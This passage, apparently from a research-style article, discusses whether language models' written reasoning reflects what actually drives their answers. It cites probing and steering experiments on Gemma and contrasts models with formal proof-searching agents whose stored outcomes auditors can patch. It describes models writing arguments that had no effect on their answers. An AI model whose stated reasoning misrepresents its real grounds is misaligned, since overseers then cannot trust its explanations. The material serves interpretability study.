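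Other work from 2026 tries to link internal states to written reasoning on a larger scale. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning, then removes them to see whether the direct answer depends on them. Jia and Mu trained simple classifiers to predict from Gemma's activations whether it would ignore an inserted error, correct it or follow it. The classifiers did clearly better than always guessing the most common response. But information that predicts a model's behavior does not always cause it, and pushing the activations in the directions they had identified mostly failed to change what the model did. At the strongest setting, it altered about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

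### Why formal agents start from a different place

If a proof-searching agent records its proofs, the record is faithful, because finding those proofs triggered the action. The reason it records can still be bad, as when an empty proof leads the agent to reject an action. A language model, by contrast, may write a good argument that had no effect on its answer.

The exception is an agent with a halting oracle, such as the one that tries 5 first for both actions, because it leaves no proof on record. If an auditor supplies a proof afterwards, it may not be the reason the agent acted, which is a smaller version of the problem with a language model's explanations.

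Patching can show that a stored outcome caused a formal agent's choice, but not that the outcome was well founded. If an auditor overwrites the outcome stored for action 1 with 15 just before the final comparison, Agents 0-0 and 20-20 both switch to action 1, because each has 10 stored for action 2. Both agents act on their stored outcomes, including the 0 that Agent 0-0 took from the top of its own list.
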